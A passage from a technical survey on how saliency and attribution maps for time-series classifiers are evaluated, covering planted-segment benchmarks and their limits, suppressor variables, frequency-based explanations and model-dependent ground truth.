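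The integrated gradients scores are more relevant to the question about transformers. On SeqComb-MV, the score of 0.330 is low compared with TimeX but far above chance, since only 2.5–5% of the cells are planted. An existing method can therefore produce useful maps of a transformer. The strong result on LowVar calls for some caution because the planted values lie around 1.5 or −1.5, and a reference of zero makes such values easy to credit. A low-variance segment around zero would be a harder test.

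Integrated gradients scored 0.330 with four channels and 0.576 with one, but the share of planted cells was also only a quarter as large with four channels. After correcting for prevalence, the scores are about 0.30 and 0.50. The remaining gap is consistent with confusion between channels, but the two scores come from separately trained networks, and the paper doesn't score the channels individually.

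### Which findings have held since 2025

Newer tests confirm that attribution maps depend on the network, even within one family. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, the 2025 study of ResNet and InceptionTime, found that the same methods matched the mask much better on one network than on the other, although both classified the sine waves almost perfectly. The WebTraffic results from 2026 show a similar gap between convolutional networks, but those networks also differed in accuracy.

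The 2020 finding that methods hardly differ has not held up as well. On the same transformer, AUC-PR for LowVar ranged from 0.14 to 0.87 across methods, and permutation sampling clearly beat KernelSHAP on all of Turbé and colleagues' networks. Such differences may not have shown up on the box benchmark because its informative cells are so redundant. The claim that transformers have the worst maps is even weaker, because it conflicts with the averages in the paper it comes from.

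Plain LSTMs produced the weakest maps in all of the group's own tests, and the bidirectional LSTM also came last in Turbé and colleagues' perturbation test. Anyone who needs to explain an LSTM's predictions should first plant segments early, in the middle and late in the series, and check whether the maps highlight all three.

Recent work often avoids the confusion between channels instead of solving it. *TimeSliver*, a network from 2026 with built-in explanations, describes each short window of a series by how often its values fall into certain ranges and by the output of learned filters. It multiplies the two descriptions, adds the products over all windows, and computes the class scores with a single linear layer. This lets users read off each window's contribution directly, much as in CAM.

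On one synthetic dataset, TimeSliver reached an AUC-PR of 0.94, about 10% better than the next best method. Across four synthetic and three real datasets, the paper reports that it outperformed other methods by 11% on average. But TimeSliver scores only time points, so these results can't show whether it would find the right channel. The paper also states that attention weights often fail to match the true importance, but the papers it cites for this are from 2019 to 2021 and include both sides of the dispute over text classifiers.

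State-space models are the newest family of networks for long series. Like an LSTM, they carry a state from one step to the next, but they update it with a simpler, mostly linear rule. *MambaSL* (2026) uses a single layer of one such model, Mamba, and reports the best accuracy on a standard collection of multichannel classification datasets, 1.41 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. It does not study saliency maps. *READ* (2026) proposes an attribution method for Mamba, but for networks that classify video.

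Neither paper tests maps on time series with a planted segment, so it is unclear whether any of the earlier findings carry over. Vanishing saliency would be the first thing to check, because a state-space model also multiplies its old state by a factor at every step. If those factors are well below one, gradients for early time points will shrink as they do in an LSTM.

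## What a planted segment cannot establish

A network can pass the earlier checks by classifying new series accurately, falling to chance without the planted segment and staying accurate on the segment alone. Its saliency map may still be right when it differs from the mask, and a match may reveal little about how the method performs elsewhere.

### Networks that use part of the segment

Ismail and colleagues expect the map of an accurate network to highlight only informative inputs. That is a reasonable standard for precision, but it doesn't imply that the map should highlight every informative input.

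Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) planted squares, triangles and half-circles 40 time points long in series of 400 points. Their method, CENDRe, looks for patterns that a convolutional network responds to across a dataset, then marks where each one occurs. For a planted square, CENDRe gave the corners the most weight, while an older method, ECLAD-ts, marked the whole square uniformly and so matched the mask of the planted segment better. On series that contained either a square or nothing, ECLAD-ts scored 0.81 and CENDRe 0.71, averaged over three architectures and eleven random seeds.

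Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the networks used only part of each shape, and that the broader marking scored higher because it covered points the networks did not use. They also note that they had tuned ECLAD-ts to maximise this score. Partial use is plausible here, but the same explanation could be given for almost any map with low recall. Replacing the middle of the square in one test and its edges in another would check it. If only the edges affect the prediction, the map was right to leave out the middle.

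Partial use affects some metrics far more than others. Suppose a network uses only five points at each edge of the square, and a map gives those ten points the highest scores and ranks the other 390 at random. Average precision is then below 0.4, although the map highlights every point the network used. Relevance mass accuracy, however, is close to 1 if the other 390 scores are close to zero. Holzapfel and colleagues chose mass accuracy partly for this reason.

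The logic datasets of Schwenke and Atzmueller offer a stricter solution. For each sequence, they identify the smallest sets of inputs that determine the class, and every input that carries information about it. When an AND rule is true, the smallest set contains all its inputs. When an OR rule is true because two inputs are positive, either one is enough, so a map need not rank both above the irrelevant inputs. They also generate every possible sequence, so a network with 100% accuracy must follow the rule on all of them. About 75% of their networks reached 100%.

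This approach works only for tiny problems, because nobody can generate every possible series of real numbers.

### Useful points without class information

Low precision seems more serious than low recall, but a network can have good reason to use points outside the mask. Suppose two sensors share a slow drift d, and only the first contains the class signal:

x₁ = y + d + e₁

x₂ = d + e₂

Here y is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, d has a standard deviation of 2, and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The values of x₂ have the same distribution in both classes, so a classifier that sees only x₂ can do no better than 50%. With x₁ alone it can reach 69%, because the drift often outweighs the signal. The best linear rule predicts the class from the sign of

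x₁ − 0.94x₂.

Subtracting x₂ removes most of the drift and raises accuracy to 92%. These figures follow from the definitions and are not published results.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues (2014) used similar examples in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn that a large weight on a brain signal doesn't show that the signal is related to the task. Wilming and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for popular attribution methods on a problem with two inputs. When the noise in the inputs was correlated, most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance.

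With a reference of zero, the SHAP values for the rule above are x₁ and −0.94x₂, with average sizes of about 1.8 and 1.5. Scoring against a mask that marks only the first sensor would therefore count 46% of the saliency as wrong, even though these SHAP values are exact.

Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with a value based on the covariance between that input and the model's output. In this example, the covariance is about 1.5 for x₁ and zero for x₂. These values correctly show that the class signal is in x₁, but they miss the model's reliance on x₂. Replacing x₂ with an unrelated drift lowers accuracy to 64%, which is worse than using x₁ alone. Whether to use the weights or the covariances depends on whether the reader wants to learn about the model or the data.

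Testing the network on the segment alone would reveal a suppressor this strong, but a weaker one is easier to miss. If the drift has a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy in the same test falls only from 95% to 90%, although the weight of x₂ is still half that of x₁.

Generating each channel's background independently, as Ismail and colleagues did, rules out suppressors in other channels, but the planted segment's own channel can still contain them. If the background drifts slowly, as an ECG's baseline does with breathing, a network can use the points beside the planted segment to estimate the drift and subtract it.

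### Evidence from a missing pattern

A network that separates series with a square from series without one must identify the second class by the absence of a square. That absence has no natural location in the series, and CAM, SHAP and attention weights each treat it differently.

Suppose a convolutional network has one feature map, which is high at squares and zero elsewhere. In a series without a square, the map is zero everywhere, so the CAM for "no square" is flat. The score for that class comes entirely from the output layer's bias.

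When a series has no square, the points to which SHAP assigns attribution depend on the reference series. If the reference has a square at points 100 to 139, replacing those points with the real values removes the square, so they receive the attribution. A reference with its square at points 300 to 339 moves the attribution to those points, and averaging over many references spreads it across the series. Softmax attention weights add up to 1, so some are positive even when the series has no planted segment.

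If a series contains no planted pattern, a mask of planted patterns is all zeros. Holzapfel and colleagues therefore treat the absence of each pattern as a pattern of its own. If a square covers 40 of 400 points, its absence mask covers the other 360, and if there is no square, the absence mask covers all 400. A method then gets credit for detecting that the square is absent.

However, this credit is almost guaranteed. A map with random scores would have about 90% of its saliency inside the absence mask when the series contains a square, and 100% when it doesn't. Scores for absence should therefore appear separately from scores for presence, with a random map's score for comparison. It is simpler to leave out series without a pattern, as the WebTraffic test did, but then the test doesn't cover those predictions.

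### Classes defined by frequency or trend

A planted segment can only represent class information that is confined to particular time steps. Some classes differ instead in a property of the whole series, such as its dominant frequency. Researchers call such a property a latent feature.

Suppose series in class A are sine waves with a period of 10 time points and those in class B have a period of 20, with equal amplitudes and random starting points. A single value has the same distribution in both classes, so no time point is informative on its own. But two values ten points apart are equal in class A and opposite in class B. A network could multiply every such pair and add up the products:

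S = Σ x(t) · x(t + 10).

A model can separate two classes of wave by summing x(t)x(t + 10) over the series. A positive sum indicates class A, and a negative sum indicates class B. Away from the ends of the series, the gradient at point t is x(t + 10) + x(t − 10), which equals 2x(t) in class A and −2x(t) in class B. With a reference of zero, the SHAP value is x(t)² in class A and −x(t)² in class B. In both classes, both maps therefore highlight the crests and troughs of the wave and fade where it crosses zero. The maps correctly describe the calculation, but a reader would probably conclude that the peaks matter, even though their spacing separates the classes.

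Trends cause a similar problem. If one class rises steadily and the other falls, and they cross at zero in the middle of the series, the best linear rule in white noise weights each point in proportion to its distance from the middle. The middle third then gets only a ninth of the total weight, although the trend runs through it too.

In *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi compared planted shapes with latent features in ten synthetic experiments. Four used a distinctive shape that covered 20% of the series, placed at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or at random. The other six used series made of one or ten sine waves, with classes that differed in frequency, phase or amplitude. The team trained six networks, including versions with saliency-guided training and an LSTM with input-cell attention. Their accuracies were:

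| Network | Planted shape | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85% | 97% | 52% | 99.8% |
| LSTM, guided training | 82% | 91% | 54% | 92% |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 93% | 94% | 95% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 62% | 96% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Convolutional network, guided training | 87% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| TCN | 74% | 96% | 98% | 99.8% |

The team explained the predictions with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, the weights from input-cell attention, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of a series. They concluded that the methods did not give interpretable maps when the class depended on a latent feature.

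The accuracies support that conclusion, because every network except the two ordinary LSTMs on phase did at least as well on the latent features as on the planted shapes. A failure to learn therefore cannot explain the poor maps. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data* (2023), stated more bluntly that, to the group's knowledge, no existing method for explaining trained models could highlight latent information.

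Attention did better here than in most of the tests covered earlier. Schröder and colleagues found input-cell attention consistently reliable and recommend a network with this mechanism when other methods produce uninformative maps. They also name input-cell attention, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as the best candidates for adaptation to latent features. Input-cell attention has the advantage of weighting the inputs directly, before the LSTM mixes them.

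If a map has no clear pattern, they suggest a counterfactual method, which finds a similar series from the other class and shows how the two differ. In their examples, this made differences in amplitude and phase easy to see. But an unclear map doesn't prove that the class depends on a latent feature, because a bad map of a local pattern can look just as unclear.

Scoring frequencies instead of time points is a better solution. *Explanation Space* (2024) shows this for FordA, a real dataset of engine noise, where the explanation over time is complex and hard to read, while the explanation by frequency has only a few dominant components.

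CENDRe uses the same idea, and its synthetic data include a mask to test it. Holzapfel and colleagues planted peaks in narrow frequency bands, such as 70–75 Hz, and marked those bands instead of a stretch of time. To score frequencies, the program converts the series into its frequency components and back before passing it to the network. This leaves the prediction unchanged but lets the program compute gradients for each component. The resulting frequency maps concentrated in the planted bands, while the maps over time had no interpretable pattern.

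They kept this test to one channel because they feared that, with several, the networks would learn local shapes in the leftover background instead of the bands. They argue that a synthetic benchmark is informative only if it is built so that the model's behaviour is highly predictable, and that this condition is hard to meet even with simpler datasets.

### The same mask for every model

Rawal and colleagues raised the most widely applicable objection in 2025, which is that a mask stays the same whichever model made the prediction. Suppose two networks pass every check, but one uses the left half of the planted segment and the other uses the right half. If an experimenter accidentally swapped their maps, both maps would be wrong, but their average score against the mask would not change.

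*Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* had already objected in 2019 that using planted answers means assuming a network cannot learn irrelevant objects. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) extends this objection to groups of models that perform equally well but work differently. It shows that comparing explanations with a fixed ideal hides those differences.

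AXE is an alternative that needs neither a mask nor altered inputs. For each explanation, it finds other examples with similar values for the highest-scored inputs. If the model gives most of these neighbours the same prediction as the original example, the explanation gets a high score.

In 2025, the team tested AXE on ten models that based their decisions only on a protected attribute, such as sex or race. An adversary had built the models so that SHAP or LIME would attribute their decisions to a harmless input. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten cases. Two perturbation scores failed to do so in ten of their twenty comparisons.

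This is good evidence against relying on perturbation scores, but AXE can still miss that a model uses only part of a segment. If two halves of a segment always carry the same information, both predict the model's output equally well, even if the model uses only one. The team tested AXE only on tabular data. In a long time series with a moving pattern, few other series would have similar values at the same time points, so useful neighbours would be harder to find.

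Baer cites the 2025 objection and defends planted segments as a sanity check, since the experimenter controls where the class information lies.

Both sides are right about different uses of the mask. If a network has passed the removal tests and the background contains no suppressors, everything the network used should lie inside the segment, so a map that strongly highlights points outside it is probably wrong. But the mask can't show which points inside the segment the network used, so it can't show which of two maps is more accurate if both stay inside.

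### Fixing the model as well as the data

One way to meet the objection is to write the classifier by hand, so that how it uses the input is also known. Le Nguyen and Ifrim did this with their model that counts cycles in planted sine waves. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Guidotti (2021) used rule-based classifiers in the same way for tabular data. They point out that this setup works only for attribution methods that need nothing but the classifier's inputs and outputs. It could test KernelSHAP, but not CAM, which needs feature maps, or attention weights, which need an attention layer.

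Setting a small network's weights by hand removes that limit, and *AttributionLab* does this for images. For time series, an experimenter could give a convolutional network one filter shaped like the planted pattern, with a threshold high enough to ignore noise. CAM and SHAP could then explain the same model, and the filter's weights would show which points it used. Such a network is much simpler than a trained one, so a method that succeeds on it may still fail when hundreds of learned filters overlap.

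Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose a different approach in 2026. Their framework does not fix the model's logic. It trains an ordinary classifier and measures how much the output changes when they remove one part of a bird from the picture behind each series. The ground truth therefore depends on the model, as Rawal and colleagues want. These are the results for time series, where higher is better on both measures and 0.5 is chance for AUC:

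| Method | Overlap with measured importance | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| TSHAP, sliding window | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

RISE hides random stretches of the series and scores each point by the model's average output when that point is visible. Of the methods tested, it most resembles the removal procedure that defines the ground truth, which may have given it an advantage.

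The framework's tabular test shows this problem more clearly. It lowers one input by a hundredth of its range and measures the change in output, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Plain gradients scored 0.98 for overlap, while KernelSHAP scored 0.60. Rawal and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that for many perturbation scores one can construct an attribution method that is optimal by definition. Measuring the model directly therefore replaces one assumption with another, because the experimenter has to choose what counts as removing an input.

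Removing a wing usually changes the length of the bird's outline, which could shift later points in the time series. The team keeps the centre point fixed so that positions correspond, but this fixes only the point they measure distances from. If the series do shift, part of the measured change comes from the shift rather than the missing wing.

### From planted patterns to real recordings

A method that does well on one planted pattern can fail on another, even when both tests are synthetic. On planted sine waves, the sliding-window version of TSHAP had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the correct scores, but on the bird outlines its AUC was no better than chance. The metrics, classifiers and reference series also differed between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

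Real data combine several difficulties, including correlated channels, repeated patterns, wrong labels and classes that depend on many weak signs. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* excludes such complications by design.

Results on real recordings alone cannot establish what planted segments leave open. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t get me wrong*, tested nine attribution methods on six real datasets with five metrics, and no method was consistently best. Without a mask, it is hard to tell how much of that variation comes from the methods and how much from the metrics.

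Holzapfel and colleagues also applied CENDRe to vibrations from faulty bearings. It marked frequency bands that engineers commonly inspect, such as one near 2,000 Hz. This agreement is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as comparing ECG maps with the QRS complex, because a network may not use the features experts use.

Known causes of failure carry over best to real data. CAM's blur depends on the receptive field and on how much the network shortens its feature maps, and both can be calculated for a network trained on real data. A zero reference hides a sensor's drop to zero in a factory just as it does in a simulation. An average score such as 0.7 has no comparable explanation, so there is little reason to expect the same score on new data.

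An experimenter can narrow the gap between synthetic and real data by planting patterns in real recordings with randomly assigned labels. But in ECGs, the correlated leads may act as suppressors, so a more realistic background can make the mask less reliable. And because the planted pattern is still artificial, a method that finds an added bump among real heartbeats may not find the subtle changes that distinguish a diseased heart from a healthy one.
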